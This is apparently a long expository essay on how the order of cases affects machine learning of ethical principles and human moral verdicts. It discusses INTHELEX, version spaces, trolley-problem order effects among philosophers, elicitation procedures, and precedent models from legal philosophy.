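INTHELEX can revisit its earlier repairs, which its designers call backtracking. The program keeps a list of the repairs it has made to each clause, with the old version, the new version and the example that prompted the change. When it can't generalize a clause to cover a positive example, it restores an older version from the list and looks for a different repair that fits every example seen so far. It adds another clause only if that fails. When a clause covers a negative example and no ordinary condition can exclude that example, the program also backtracks before adding an "unless" condition, which it could never remove.

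Di Mauro and colleagues tested the method on an invented rule with four conditions linking three objects. They generated 100 positive and 100 negative examples at random and gave them to INTHELEX in 100 different orders. Without backtracking, INTHELEX found the right rule in 55 of the orders when each example described relations among four objects, and in 99 when each described relations among six. With backtracking, it found the right rule in every order for both four and six objects.

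Both problems used the same hidden rule and the same program, so the size of an order effect depends heavily on the examples. A program that was stable on someone else's data may not be stable on a new record.

In the 45 failures on the four-object problem, INTHELEX still accounted for all the examples, but only by listing an average of 31 exceptions, compared with about nine when it succeeded. Even the successful runs produced four clauses on average where one would have been enough, although a clean-up step can delete the redundant ones. With backtracking, the program ended with a single clause every time and took 13 seconds on average instead of 44. It rarely had to go back far, and withdrew fewer than two repairs each time it backtracked.

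The 2004 experiment used a longer hidden rule and 34 orders. Without backtracking, INTHELEX found the rule in 21 of them when all the negative examples came first, and in 14 when positive and negative examples were mixed. With backtracking, it found the rule in all 34 under both arrangements. Di Mauro and colleagues conclude that putting the negative examples first helps. With so few orders, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the constructed example, where negative cases stored at the start prevented the bad merges.

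These results don't carry over easily to ethical principles. The data were artificial, and the hidden rule was a single clause, whereas the medical and driving principles both have several. When the target is a single clause, a clause that can't be repaired proves that the program made a wrong choice earlier, and undoing enough choices will lead it to the right clause. With several clauses, the same failure may just mean that the principle needs another clause. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that a clause may have been built from three examples that belong under one clause of the true definition and two that belong under another. They suggest going back to an earlier repair and reconsidering the later examples, or splitting off the examples that most resemble the new one, but they tested neither idea.

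The method also needs far more examples than most ethical records contain. In the 2004 experiment, the researchers gradually removed training examples. INTHELEX with backtracking found the rule every time with 100 examples, 78% of the time with 40, 25% of the time with 20, and never with ten.

Backtracking can't resolve the original tie either. When the third case arrives, the program goes back and looks for a single clause that covers all three cases. There isn't one, so it adds a clause as before, and the order of cases still determines the principle. Backtracking corrects an early choice only if a later case contradicts it.

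### Keeping every principle that fits

A learner can avoid committing early by keeping every hypothesis that fits. The set of all rules of a given form that fit the cases so far is a version space, an idea that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed in his 1978 thesis. If V(E) is the version space for a record E, then adding new cases w gives

V(E ∪ w) = V(E) ∩ V(w).

Each case removes the rules that are inconsistent with it. The rules left at the end are those consistent with every case, whatever order the cases are considered in.

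The learner needs to store only the most specific and the most general of these rules, since everything between them also fits. But Cornuéjols (1993) points out in *Getting Order Independence in Incremental Learning* that the number of these boundary rules can grow exponentially. A version space can also become empty when an example doesn't match any rule of the assumed form, which happens easily, according to the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. In an ethical record, one mistaken verdict could empty the version space.

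The version space is easy to use when principles are made of lower bounds and can have any number of clauses. For any unjudged comparison x, let −x be the same comparison with the actions swapped.

1. If x is at least as high on every duty as some judged positive case, every principle that fits the record favours the first action.
2. If −x is at least as high on every duty as some judged positive case, every fitting principle favours the second action.
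3. Otherwise, the record leaves x open.

The third rule holds because two principles can fit every verdict on record and still give different answers on x, which leaves the question unsettled. The first principle has one clause per judged case and gives no preference on x. The second adds a clause with x's own values as its bounds, so it covers x. The added clause covers only comparisons at least as high as x. No stored negative case is that high, because otherwise −x would have met the condition in the second rule, so the enlarged principle also fits the record.

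In the constructed example, the three principles differ on exactly the 23 comparisons that the record leaves open. A verdict on (1, −1, 0) would settle eight of them, including that comparison and its mirror image. In the driving record, the six verdicts settle only 3,290 of the 18,225 comparisons, or 18%. INTHELEX's repair procedure answered 3,410, so it went beyond the verdicts in 120. A learner that answers many more adds preferences that don't follow from the verdicts. It may need to, because a machine that asked about the other 82% would be of little use, but the maintainer should know which answers come from the experts and which from the learner.

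### The order as a hidden preference

Cornuéjols explains why a learner that saves memory by dropping alternatives can't be order-independent in general. A learner avoids order effects if it can always find the best hypothesis for the data so far and never forgets a hypothesis that might become the best later. If it lacks either ability, the order of the data may influence which hypothesis it ends with, much as a built-in preference would. This influence is harder to detect than a written rule such as "prefer fewer clauses" because it isn't in any particular part of the program.

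He then proves that discarding a hypothesis has the same effect as receiving extra examples that nobody supplied. For example, merging A and B produces the clause (0, −1, −1), which the program would have learned if the experts had also preferred an action that was worse on privacy and harm prevention and no better on honesty. They gave no such verdict, and it is hard to imagine that they would.

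Cornuéjols's last theorem is that no fixed rule for discarding hypotheses can leave the final result unaffected for every possible set of examples. To discard hypotheses without affecting the result, the learner would have to know which examples are still to come, but its rule can use only those it has already received. Order effects don't arise in every record, though. In the constructed example, three well-chosen negative cases were enough to remove them.

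Some researchers see the influence of order as an opportunity. Cornuéjols gives the analogy of a teacher who helps students by presenting material in a sensible sequence. Wenzel and Hotz, in *The Role of Sequences for Incremental Learning*, argue that an order-sensitive learner trained in the best order might outperform one that isn't order-sensitive. They trained a program to recognize handwritten digits using 100 random sequences of the same images. Its error rate varied widely during training but was 23% at the end of every sequence. In another experiment, a version-space program learned to identify balconies in photographs of buildings. In one comparison, swapping the last two photographs reduced the number of examples it needed from 12 to 11.

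Wenzel and Hotz could tell which sequences were better because they knew the correct label of every test image. Nobody has the correct answers to unjudged ethical cases, so a maintainer who looks for the best order is choosing those answers. In the constructed example, anyone who wants the robot to favour honesty can get that result by holding back case C until the end. The case record should therefore state when each case arrived and who chose the order.

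### Holding difficult cases back

Another remedy is the buffering mentioned earlier for the clustering program COBWEB. With buffering, a program holds back an example when the best way of adding it is barely better than the second best. Talavera and Roure (1998) tested this on a similar program in *A Buffering Strategy to Avoid Ordering Effects in Clustering*.

They tested the method on four standard data sets, using both random orders and especially bad ones. Without buffering, the bad orders lowered the quality of the groups by 35–40%. Buffering improved those results by up to 20%, but they remained well below the results for random orders. Buffering worked much better when the program could also merge and split groups it had already formed. On the larger of two soybean data sets, the quality score for bad orders then rose from 0.95 to 1.16, about the same as for random orders. But the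 program put at least 96% of the examples into the buffer to reach that score, so it was learning from nearly all the data at once.

Buffering has a particular drawback for ethical principles: while a case is in the buffer, the principle may not fit it, and the machine may do what the experts have just rejected. Talavera and Roure note that a system must either process its buffer quickly before acting or act on incomplete knowledge. If the record is short, a maintainer can avoid the problem by relearning from all the cases. Even if the program held back A, B and C until it had seen them all, it would still face the tie between honesty and privacy.

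### A shuffle test

A maintainer can find out how much a principle depends on order by running the learner on the same verdicts in many different orders. Wenzel and Hotz measure order sensitivity by how widely the error rates spread across the sequences. Unjudged ethical cases have no known errors, so the test has to count disagreements instead:

1. Fix the duties, the scores, the learner's settings and a set of unjudged comparisons, such as the one used for the flip rate.
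2. Draw 100 random orders of the case record. If there are six cases or fewer, use every order, since there are at most 720.
3. Add some orders that are likely to cause trouble, such as one that groups similar cases together and one that leaves the simplest cases until last.
4. Run the learner from the beginning on each order. Check each final principle against the whole record, and count its exceptions.
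5. Run every final principle on the unjudged comparisons, in both directions. Count the comparisons on which the principles don't all agree, and separately those on which two principles have opposite preferences.
6. Send the experts a sample of the disagreements, starting with the opposite preferences.

If a particular result occurs in at least 3% of all orders, 100 random orders have about a 95% chance of including it. The deliberately bad orders matter because random ones can make a learner look more stable than it is, as they did for Talavera and Roure's clustering program. If the learner makes random choices, the maintainer should also run it several times on a single order to see how much the results vary when the order stays the same. For a learner that starts afresh each time, as GenEth does, shuffling the list of duties is also worthwhile.

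No one seems to have published a test that shuffles the cases in an ethical case record. Anderson and Anderson present the driving cases in one order and don't report trying another. But there are only six cases, so we can work out what INTHELEX's repair procedure would do in all 720 orders, assuming it tries its oldest clause first. The table shows the results with and without storing a negative case for each duty at the start.

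| Final principle | Six cases only | With a negative case per duty stored first |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital case shares a clause with the lane change; no exceptions | 192 orders (27%) | 240 orders (33%) |
| The hospital case shares a clause with the pedestrian case; no exceptions | 96 orders (13%) | 480 orders (67%) |
| At least one exception | 432 orders (60%) | none |

The published order, which produces the principle in the top row, was lucky because it begins with case 1, whose negative case prevents the bad merges. Before case 1 is added, the procedure can merge any of the other five cases into a single loose clause. If that clause covers case 1's negative case, the procedure then has to list an exception, as it did for the care robot. The loose clause remains, so under the principle, overriding the driver slightly for no benefit is equal to leaving the driver alone.

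The extra negative cases eliminate the exceptions but not the order effect. The two remaining principles differ on 840 of the 18,213 unjudged comparisons, or about 5%, though they never rank two actions in opposite orders. One disagreement concerns a driver who is mildly over the speed limit when nobody is in danger. If leaving this driver in control scores (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), it is preferable under one principle, because merging the hospital case with the lane change lowered the bound on speed in the clause that covers both. Under the other principle, neither action is preferable. Ethicists can be asked to judge this situation, since Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test included a question about such a driver.

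A maintainer could add their answer to the record and run the shuffle test again. But the test assumes that the ethicists would have given the same verdicts if they had seen the cases in a different order.

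## When the experts' verdicts depend on order

Experiments on moral judgment give reason to doubt that assumption. Many of them use the trolley problem, a pair of dilemmas in which a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert the car onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop the car is to push somebody in front of it. Most people accept diverting the car and object to pushing, but they are less likely to accept diverting it if they have just judged Push.

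### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether professional philosophers resist this effect. They gave pairs of dilemmas in varying order to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Besides the trolley pair, they compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many people in each group rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad:

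| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| people outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| the 91 philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order mainly changes the verdict on Switch. People who see Switch first tend to accept it, while those who see Push first usually judge Switch almost as harshly as Push. Both groups usually condemn Push.

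In this study, the order also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the general principle that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why diverting the car might be acceptable when pushing is not. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the drunk-driving pair favored the same answer as the order of the trolley pair, the figures were 70% and 28%. By then all the philosophers had read the same dilemmas. Schwitzgebel thinks that some of them picked a principle to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced.

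A larger study confirmed the effect on verdicts but not the effect on the doctrine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor that drops a person in front of the car. The effect size is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

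| Dilemma | Average if judged first | Average if judged second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

A rating of 4 meant neither good nor bad, so the average verdict on Switch moved from mildly favourable to slightly unfavourable. A case record keeps only the preferred action, so a shift across the midpoint could reverse the entry. The share of people who rated Push and Switch equally rose from 24% to 45% when Push came first.

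Philosophical training made no clear difference to the size of the order effects, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference between philosophers and other academics. Order seemed to affect ethics specialists somewhat more than other philosophers, but this could be due to chance. When Switch came second, the share who rated the two dilemmas equally rose from 26% to 56% among ethics specialists and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers.

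Reflection didn't reduce the order effect either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each dilemma, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This doubled the median time spent on the first dilemma, from 49 to 98 seconds, and made participants less likely to rate the two dilemmas equally (39% against 54%), but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem, or that they had a stable opinion about it before the study.

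This time, 59% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, as did 62% of those who saw it second. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the earlier study, too few for a fair comparison. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes which principles they endorse.

### How a verdict carries over

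Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in earlier experiments a negative verdict tended to lower people's opinion of the next action, but a positive verdict didn't raise it. In one of the studies they reviewed, 94% of people accepted diverting the car when they judged Switch first, and 78% when they judged it after Push. Just under half accepted pushing in either order.

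To test the pattern, they gave 50 people five dilemmas in which killing one person would save three railway workers. The series led from Push to Switch through three intermediate versions, so that neighbouring dilemmas differed as little as possible. Half the participants started with Push and half with Switch. Everyone rated from 1 to 6 whether the character should act.

The average rating for Push was 2.16 in both orders, while the average for Switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. When people judged Switch first, 17 of 25 approved of diverting the train. When they judged it last, 17 of 25 disapproved. Of the 20 people who started by rejecting Push, only three approved of Switch when they reached it.

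Wiegmann and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. People may feel that a prohibition needs a reason, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then apply that reason to the next dilemma. Or Push may provoke a strong emotion that affects later verdicts. They also suspect that the effect was unusually strong because each dilemma was so similar to the one before.

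This matters to anyone building a case record, because ethicists often work through variations on a theme, and GenEth encourages them to do so by prompting for cases with the opposite verdict. The people who began with Switch gave ratings close to those of other students who judged each dilemma alone, so starting with the most acceptable action might help. But the maintainer would have to know in advance which action the ethicists would find most acceptable.

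### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Economists have studied a similar pattern in prices. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy each of several products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with higher numbers tended to offer more, but nearly all offered more for the better of two wines. Their valuations made sense relative to each other, although the starting point was arbitrary.

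The effect on prices may be weaker than it first seemed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But whatever the effect's size, if people adjust their later answers to fit their first one, the fit is no evidence that the first answer was right.

Suppose an ethicist's first verdict has a 70% chance of being right, and she then judges similar dilemmas to match it. Her later verdicts will agree with the first whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement leaves the chance at 70%. Agreement from a second ethicist who judges independently, and who is also right 70% of the time, would raise it. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49/(0.49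 + 0.09), or about 84%.

Ethicists who judge the same dilemmas in the same order are not fully independent, even if they never speak to each other. A panel of five people who respond like Wiegmann and colleagues' participants has about a 15% chance of being unanimous if all five judge Switch first, and nearly all the unanimous panels will approve of diverting the train. If all five judge it last, the chance is the same, but nearly all the unanimous panels will disapprove. If three judge it first and two judge it last, the chance falls to about 5%. Using one order for everybody therefore makes an unsettled dilemma more likely to be recorded as agreed.

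The order can even affect the list of duties. Suppose two panels score the trolley problem on saving lives and on not using a person as a means (the scores are invented). The differentials for acting rather than doing nothing are (4, 0) in Switch and (4, −2) in Push. The first panel starts with Switch, approves of diverting the trolley and then rejects pushing. Its positive cases, (4, 0) and (−4, 2), are consistent. The second panel starts with Push and rejects both actions. Its positive case for Switch is (−4, 0), which GenEth reports as a contradiction because doing nothing is no better on either duty.

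If the second panel resolves the contradiction by adding a duty not to kill, its principle will include a duty that the first panel never needed. GenEth's check would then have found the verdict that depended on order, but the panel would have found a reason for it, much as the philosophers in the 2012 study may have done.

### When a later verdict is better informed

A change of verdict isn't always a mistake. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of order effect. In an updating effect, people judge a later dilemma differently after judging an earlier one, perhaps because they learned something from it. Judging Push first might remind someone that the person on the sidetrack also has a claim not to be killed. A genuine ordering effect is a difference in verdicts that researchers measure after everyone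 has seen all the dilemmas.

One dilemma can change a considered belief. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Stable Moral Belief Updating*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked people how strongly they agreed with various controversial beliefs, including a utilitarian principle, then had them read a dilemma about killing a healthy person for organs that would save several others. Most rejected the killing, although the principle supported it. Participants agreed with the principle less afterwards, and the change persisted. Horne and Livengood explain that the researchers mixed the dilemma with unrelated ones and labelled only the ends of the rating scale, so participants would have found it hard to recall their first rating and adjust it deliberately. Giving up a principle because of a convincing counterexample is a normal part of moral reasoning.

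Schwitzgebel (2015) replies that his participants were experts on familiar dilemmas and probably learned nothing new in a few minutes. He adds that the question about double effect came after all the dilemmas, so the 2012 result was a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition. This is a good reply, but it relies on the 2012 result, which the 2015 study failed to reproduce.

If the later verdicts are better informed, the ethicist should have a chance to reconsider the earlier ones. When she learns something from the tenth dilemma, she has already judged the first nine without knowing it, and the coverage constraint only preserves those original answers.

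Horne and Livengood also object that perception, memory and testimony are sensitive to order, yet nobody concludes that all of them are worthless. Schwitzgebel agrees that what matters is how large and common the effects are. He and Cushman found shifts of about 10–20 percentage points in the kinds of dilemma they tried, but the details varied. In the life-vest pair, order shifted verdicts on the two dilemmas in opposite directions. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

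The philosopher Regina Rini asked why order would affect people who have taught the trolley problem for years, since they should simply remember their usual answer. She suggests that some of the philosophers had no settled answer, which would be harmless if they knew this and didn't rely on their intuitions about such cases. The 2015 study found that the order effect was no smaller among those who said their opinions were stable, but in her exchange with Schwitzgebel, Rini points out that professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable. A maintainer would therefore do better to test whether the ethicists' verdicts are stable than to ask them.

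These results also don't mean that most verdicts depend on order. An increase from 24% to 45% shows that order mattered for at least 21% of the participants, and it may not have mattered for most of the others. Trolley problems are also unusually divisive. I expect order to have less effect on verdicts about a driver who drifts out of the lane for no reason, just as it had less effect on verdicts about Push than about Switch.

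### Verdicts from language models

If a language model provides the verdicts, the order of the dilemmas can matter because, within one conversation, the model generates each answer from text that includes the earlier dilemmas and its answers to them. Starting a new conversation for each dilemma removes this influence, provided the product doesn't carry information over between conversations.

The comparisons of language models described earlier varied the model version, the reasoning mode or the wording, so the order of dilemmas needs a separate test. A maintainer can ask a model about Switch by itself, after Push, and after an unrelated dilemma, repeating each version many times because the model may answer the same question differently. If its answers after Push differ from those after the unrelated dilemma, the difference is due to Push and not just to the longer conversation.

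Verdicts collected in fresh conversations can still be wrong. Ten matching answers from one model come from the same training and may all contain the same mistake, so they are not ten independent opinions.

### An elicitation procedure

A maintainer can't remove order effects by warning the ethicists about them or telling them to think harder. It is more promising to change how the project collects verdicts:

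1. **Collect a batch of dilemmas before anyone judges them.** When GenEth prompts for a new case, put it in the next batch instead of asking for an immediate verdict. This prevents one ethicist's answer from determining which dilemma the others see next.
2. **Give each ethicist a different order.** Let as many dilemmas as possible come first for somebody, and separate close variants with unrelated cases. If the verdicts on a dilemma differ according to what came before it, the order may be responsible. If they agree across different orders, the agreement means more.
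3. **Collect written verdicts before any discussion.** This reveals disagreements that the panel might hide by following the first person to speak. Record the verdicts after discussion separately, so that it is clear who changed their mind.
4. **Show each ethicist the whole batch again, and let them revise their verdicts.** If the groups who saw different orders now agree, the earlier difference may have been due to learning. If they still disagree in line with the order they saw, it is a genuine ordering effect.
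5. **Repeat some dilemmas a few weeks later.** Use a new order for most of them and the original order for a few. Changes in the second group show how inconsistent the ethicists are anyway, and any additional changes in the first group suggest an order effect. Mix in new dilemmas, because people who remember their old answers will look more stable than they are.
6. **Store the circumstances with each verdict.** Record the date, the ethicist, the dilemmas that came before, the exact wording, and whether the verdict came before or after discussion. If a verdict later looks doubtful, the maintainer can check whether, for example, it came straight after a strong prohibition.

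When a dilemma involves numbers of victims, the effect of its wording should be checked separately. In the 2015 study, 79% of philosophers chose a risky rescue plan when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. To check for this effect, half the panel can read one version and half the other.

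A small panel can't measure an order effect precisely. A study needs about 80 people for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one from 24% to 45%. With five ethicists, a difference between orders is only a reason to look more closely at a dilemma, and finding no difference doesn't show that the verdict is stable. Shuffling the order is still worthwhile because it makes a false consensus less likely.

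If a new verdict changes with the order, the maintainer should leave the dilemma out of the case record and list it as undecided. If a verdict already in the record changes with the order, the ethicists have to consider withdrawing it.

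## How much an early verdict settles

A doubtful verdict can do more harm when more answers depend on it. An early verdict may decide dozens of comparisons that nobody has looked at. The coverage constraint fixes some of these whichever learner the project uses. The rest depend on how the learner generalizes, so a different learner might give other answers.

### What the constraint fixes

Suppose a principle covers a judged case p, so p meets every bound of some clause. Let q be a case at least as high as p on every duty. Then for each duty i,

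qᵢ ≥ pᵢ ≥ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the clause's bound on that duty. So q meets every bound too, and the principle covers it.

The same argument works for the swapped comparisons. Since −p is at least as high as −q on every duty, any principle that covered −q would also cover −p. But −p is a negative case in the record, so a principle that fits the record can cover neither. Every such principle therefore ranks the first action in q above the second, even if nobody has judged q.

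The three invented verdicts about honesty, privacy and harm prevention show how far this reaches. Their positive cases were A (1, 1, −1), B (0, −1, 2) and C (−1, 0, 2). If every differential can run from −2 to 2, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible comparisons. Verdict A settles those with honesty at 1 or 2, privacy at 1 or 2 and harm prevention anywhere from −1 to 2, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. B and C settle 12 each. Without the overlaps, that leaves 27 comparisons, and their mirror images bring the total to 54 of 125, or 43%. The record leaves the other 71 open. (The earlier count of 23 open comparisons used only the narrower range of scores in the three cases.)

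The total is 54 whatever order the verdicts arrive in. An early verdict settles no more than a late one, but it has to be consistent with fewer previous verdicts. If A comes first, the ethicists can judge it freely. After that, they can't enter a contrary verdict on any comparison it settles, because no principle would fit all the recorded verdicts.

Verdicts differ greatly in how much they settle. If the differentials run from −m to m, a verdict with the positive case p settles

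2 × (m − p₁ + 1) × (m − p₂ + 1) × … × (m − pₙ + 1)

comparisons, counting mirror images.

| Positive case | What the preferred action does | Comparisons settled (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | much better on everything | 2 |
| (1, 1, −1) | slightly better on two duties, slightly worse on one | 32 |
| (1, −1, 0) | slightly better on one, slightly worse on another | 48 |
| (1, −1, −1) | slightly better on one, slightly worse on two | 64 |

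An obvious verdict settles almost no comparisons, while one that accepts two losses for one small gain settles half of them. Ethicists probably also waver most on close calls like the second. Before entering a verdict, a maintainer can work out how many comparisons it would settle and ask for more opinions if the number is large.

Some verdicts settle a fair amount at little risk. Storing one negative case per duty at the start, as a precaution, raises the number of settled comparisons from 54 to 72. In each of the 18 added comparisons, one action is better in some respect and worse in none.

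The argument depends on the current list of duties. Suppose the ethicists add a fourth duty, also scored from −2 to 2, and decide that it played no part in A, B or C. There are now 625 comparisons, and the three verdicts settle 162 of them, or 26%. The old verdicts don't settle a new case that is worse on the added duty, however well it does on the others. Lawyers call this distinguishing, which means that the new case differs from the old one in a respect that matters.

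The argument also depends on the clauses containing only lower bounds. A principle with exceptions can cover p and still exclude a stronger case, as the care robot's principle did.

### What the learner adds

The verdicts leave 71 comparisons open, but a learner may still answer many of them. The table shows how INTHELEX's simplified repair rule handles the three verdicts, depending on which one arrives last.

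| Last case | Clear preferences | From the verdicts | From the learner | Ties | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 84 | 54 | 30 | 9 | 32 |
| A | 56 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 69 |

The 54 answers in the third column are the same in every row, and no new search can change them while the verdicts stand. The 30 answers in the next column are guesses. A single clause may produce both kinds, so someone who reads only the principle can't tell them apart, but a program can do so by comparing each answer with the judged cases.

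A rule could instead assign weights to reasons. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit give each reason for or against an action a numerical weight, which they estimate from cases with known answers. In the simplest version of their model, an action is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. If each duty had a fixed positive weight per unit, A, B and C would settle 74 comparisons, 20 more than before. In 18 of those 20, one action is again better in some respect and worse in none, so the result follows from the weights being positive. The other two are (2, 2, −2), which is verdict A doubled, and its mirror image. Weights would also leave the choice between honesty and privacy unsettled.

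MedEthEx's four verdicts showed that fixed weights can't fit every reasonable record. Alcaraz and colleagues allow for this by letting circumstances strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. They search for weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps varying a population of candidate solutions and favours those that come closest to the known answers. Such a search can end with weights that match most of the verdicts but miss one. An early verdict, whether mistaken or correct, then has less influence on later answers.

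### The result model and the reason model

Courts in common-law countries face a similar question about how far an earlier decision binds later ones. The philosopher John Horty, of the University of Maryland, has given precise accounts of several answers, two of which matter here.

Under the *result model*, an earlier decision binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. The new case must include all the reasons that favoured the winner and no new reasons for the other side. When cases consist of scores, "at least as strong" means at least as high on every duty. The result model then settles exactly the same comparisons as the coverage constraint.

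On the *reason model*, what a decision settles also depends on the court's explanation. The court ranks the reason it relied on above the opposing reasons in the case, and later courts must not contradict that ranking. Horty (2025) describes the common law as courts gradually building a shared priority ordering among reasons.

For example, a care robot has to decide whether to tell a patient's daughter about a fall. The patient is bruised, which is a reason to tell the daughter (f1), but she has asked the robot to keep the fall private, which is a reason not to (g1). A judge decides that the robot should tell the daughter because of f1, which ranks f1 above g1. In a later case, the patient is bruised and has again asked for privacy, but she has also hit her head, which is another reason to tell the daughter (f2). To decide against telling, the later judge would have to rank g1 above f1 and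 f2 together, but the first decision already ranked f1 alone above g1. The later judge must therefore also decide that the robot should tell the daughter.

Suppose a judge who gives more weight to patients' wishes had decided the first case. On the same facts, she would have ranked g1 above f1. A later judge would then have to keep the fall private whenever the patient asked for privacy and the bruise was the only reason for telling. The case with the head injury would still be open, because the first judge never weighed f2. Reasonable judges could decide the first case either way, and later judges would be bound by that decision.

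The two models agree in this example because f1 was the only reason for telling. They differ when a court has more reasons than it needs. Suppose the first patient had both a bruise and a head injury, and the judge said that the bruise alone was enough reason to tell. The next patient has only a bruise.

| | What the first decision binds | The patient with only a bruise |
|---|---|---|
| Result model | cases with at least f1 and f2 for telling, and at most g1 against | open |
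| Reason model | cases with at least f1 for telling, and at most g1 against | the robot must tell |

An early decision can therefore settle more on the reason model, and how much more depends on what the judge gave as the reason.

This difference disappears when reasons come in degrees, at least under the most natural extension of the reason model. Suppose the new case is slightly weaker on one duty. The later judge can cite that weakness as a reason on the other side, and the first judge can't have weighed it, because the duty wasn't that weak in the first case. The later judge can do this whenever the new case is weaker on any duty, so the first verdict binds only cases that are at least as strong on every duty. Horty found this collapse in his own model and has suggested a modification to avoid it.

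It would help if ethicists recorded the reason for each verdict, which GenEth doesn't store alongside the scores and the verdict itself. If the ethicists had named harm as their reason in the hay bale case, a learner could have used that to choose between the collision clause and the harm clause, which fitted equally well.

### Machine ethics built on precedent

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty propose using the reason model to give machines their norms. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) calls the approach hybrid because it takes norms from particular decisions, as machine learning does, but keeps them in a form people can read, like a hand-written rule book. Nobody has to write down every rule in advance. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) records an earlier talk on the same project, whose members also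 include the philosopher Eric Pacuit. Both summaries present a robot childminder as a possible application, and neither reports a test.

With a childminder of this kind, the parents could decide requests as they come up and give their reasons, and each decision would add a ranking of reasons. When a new request arrives, the robot would check whether the existing rankings leave only one permissible answer. If so, it would give that answer. Otherwise it would ask a parent and add the decision to the record. GenEth would instead have generalized from the earlier decisions and answered some of the unsettled requests itself. Asking avoids unexamined guesses, but it would be tiresome in a household with few decisions on record, and a self-driving car about to hit something would not have time to ask.

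In a TU Wien thesis, *Towards a generalized Reason model*, Thoelke (2024) considers Horty's model a suitable basis for combining hand-written norms with learned ones. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) supports a project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

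On this approach, how much a decision settles depends on how people describe the reasons for it. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, give the example of two parents, Jo and Jack, whose children ask for ice cream. At home, Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor. At school, she handed in her homework but didn't pay attention. Jo reasons that Emma behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and that behaving at home matters more, so Emma gets ice cream. Max then asks Jack for ice cream, having made his bed and interrupted his teacher. He too behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack has to give him ice cream.

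With only the particular facts and no general descriptions, Jo's decision establishes that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and not paying attention. It doesn't cover making beds or interrupting teachers, so Jack is free to refuse.

Leaving out the general descriptions can also constrain Jack more. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes and handed in her homework but not paid attention, and Jo had concluded that Emma behaved well both at home and at school. If only the particular facts are considered, Jo has ranked folding clothes above not paying attention. Jack must then give ice cream to a child who folded his clothes and didn't pay attention, even if that child handed in no homework. If the general descriptions are included, Jack can point out that this child misbehaved at school and Emma didn't.

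Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on AI and law, objects that such in-between descriptions aren't part of the law, because model builders add them and judges never adopted them. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the areas of law he has in mind, but they want a theory of normative reasoning in general, including ethics for AI. The objection also applies to GenEth, where every duty score is an in-between description. A driver's wish to change lanes and a driver's wish to reach a hospital both score 2 for autonomy, so a verdict about one carries over to the other. If someone other than the ethicists assigns the scores, that person partly decides which other cases each verdict applies to.

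### Path dependence in courts

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the route it took. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2001) argues that following precedent makes the common law path dependent in three ways. First, a decision becomes harder to abandon as courts build on it and people arrange their affairs around it. Second, the law stays stable for long periods and changes mostly in short bursts, when a new kind of issue arises or when a legislature or higher court intervenes. Third, the order in which cases reach the courts can shape the resulting doctrine. Hathaway applies theories from economics, biology and political science to legal history, so her article explains how bad rules could persist but doesn't measure how often they do.

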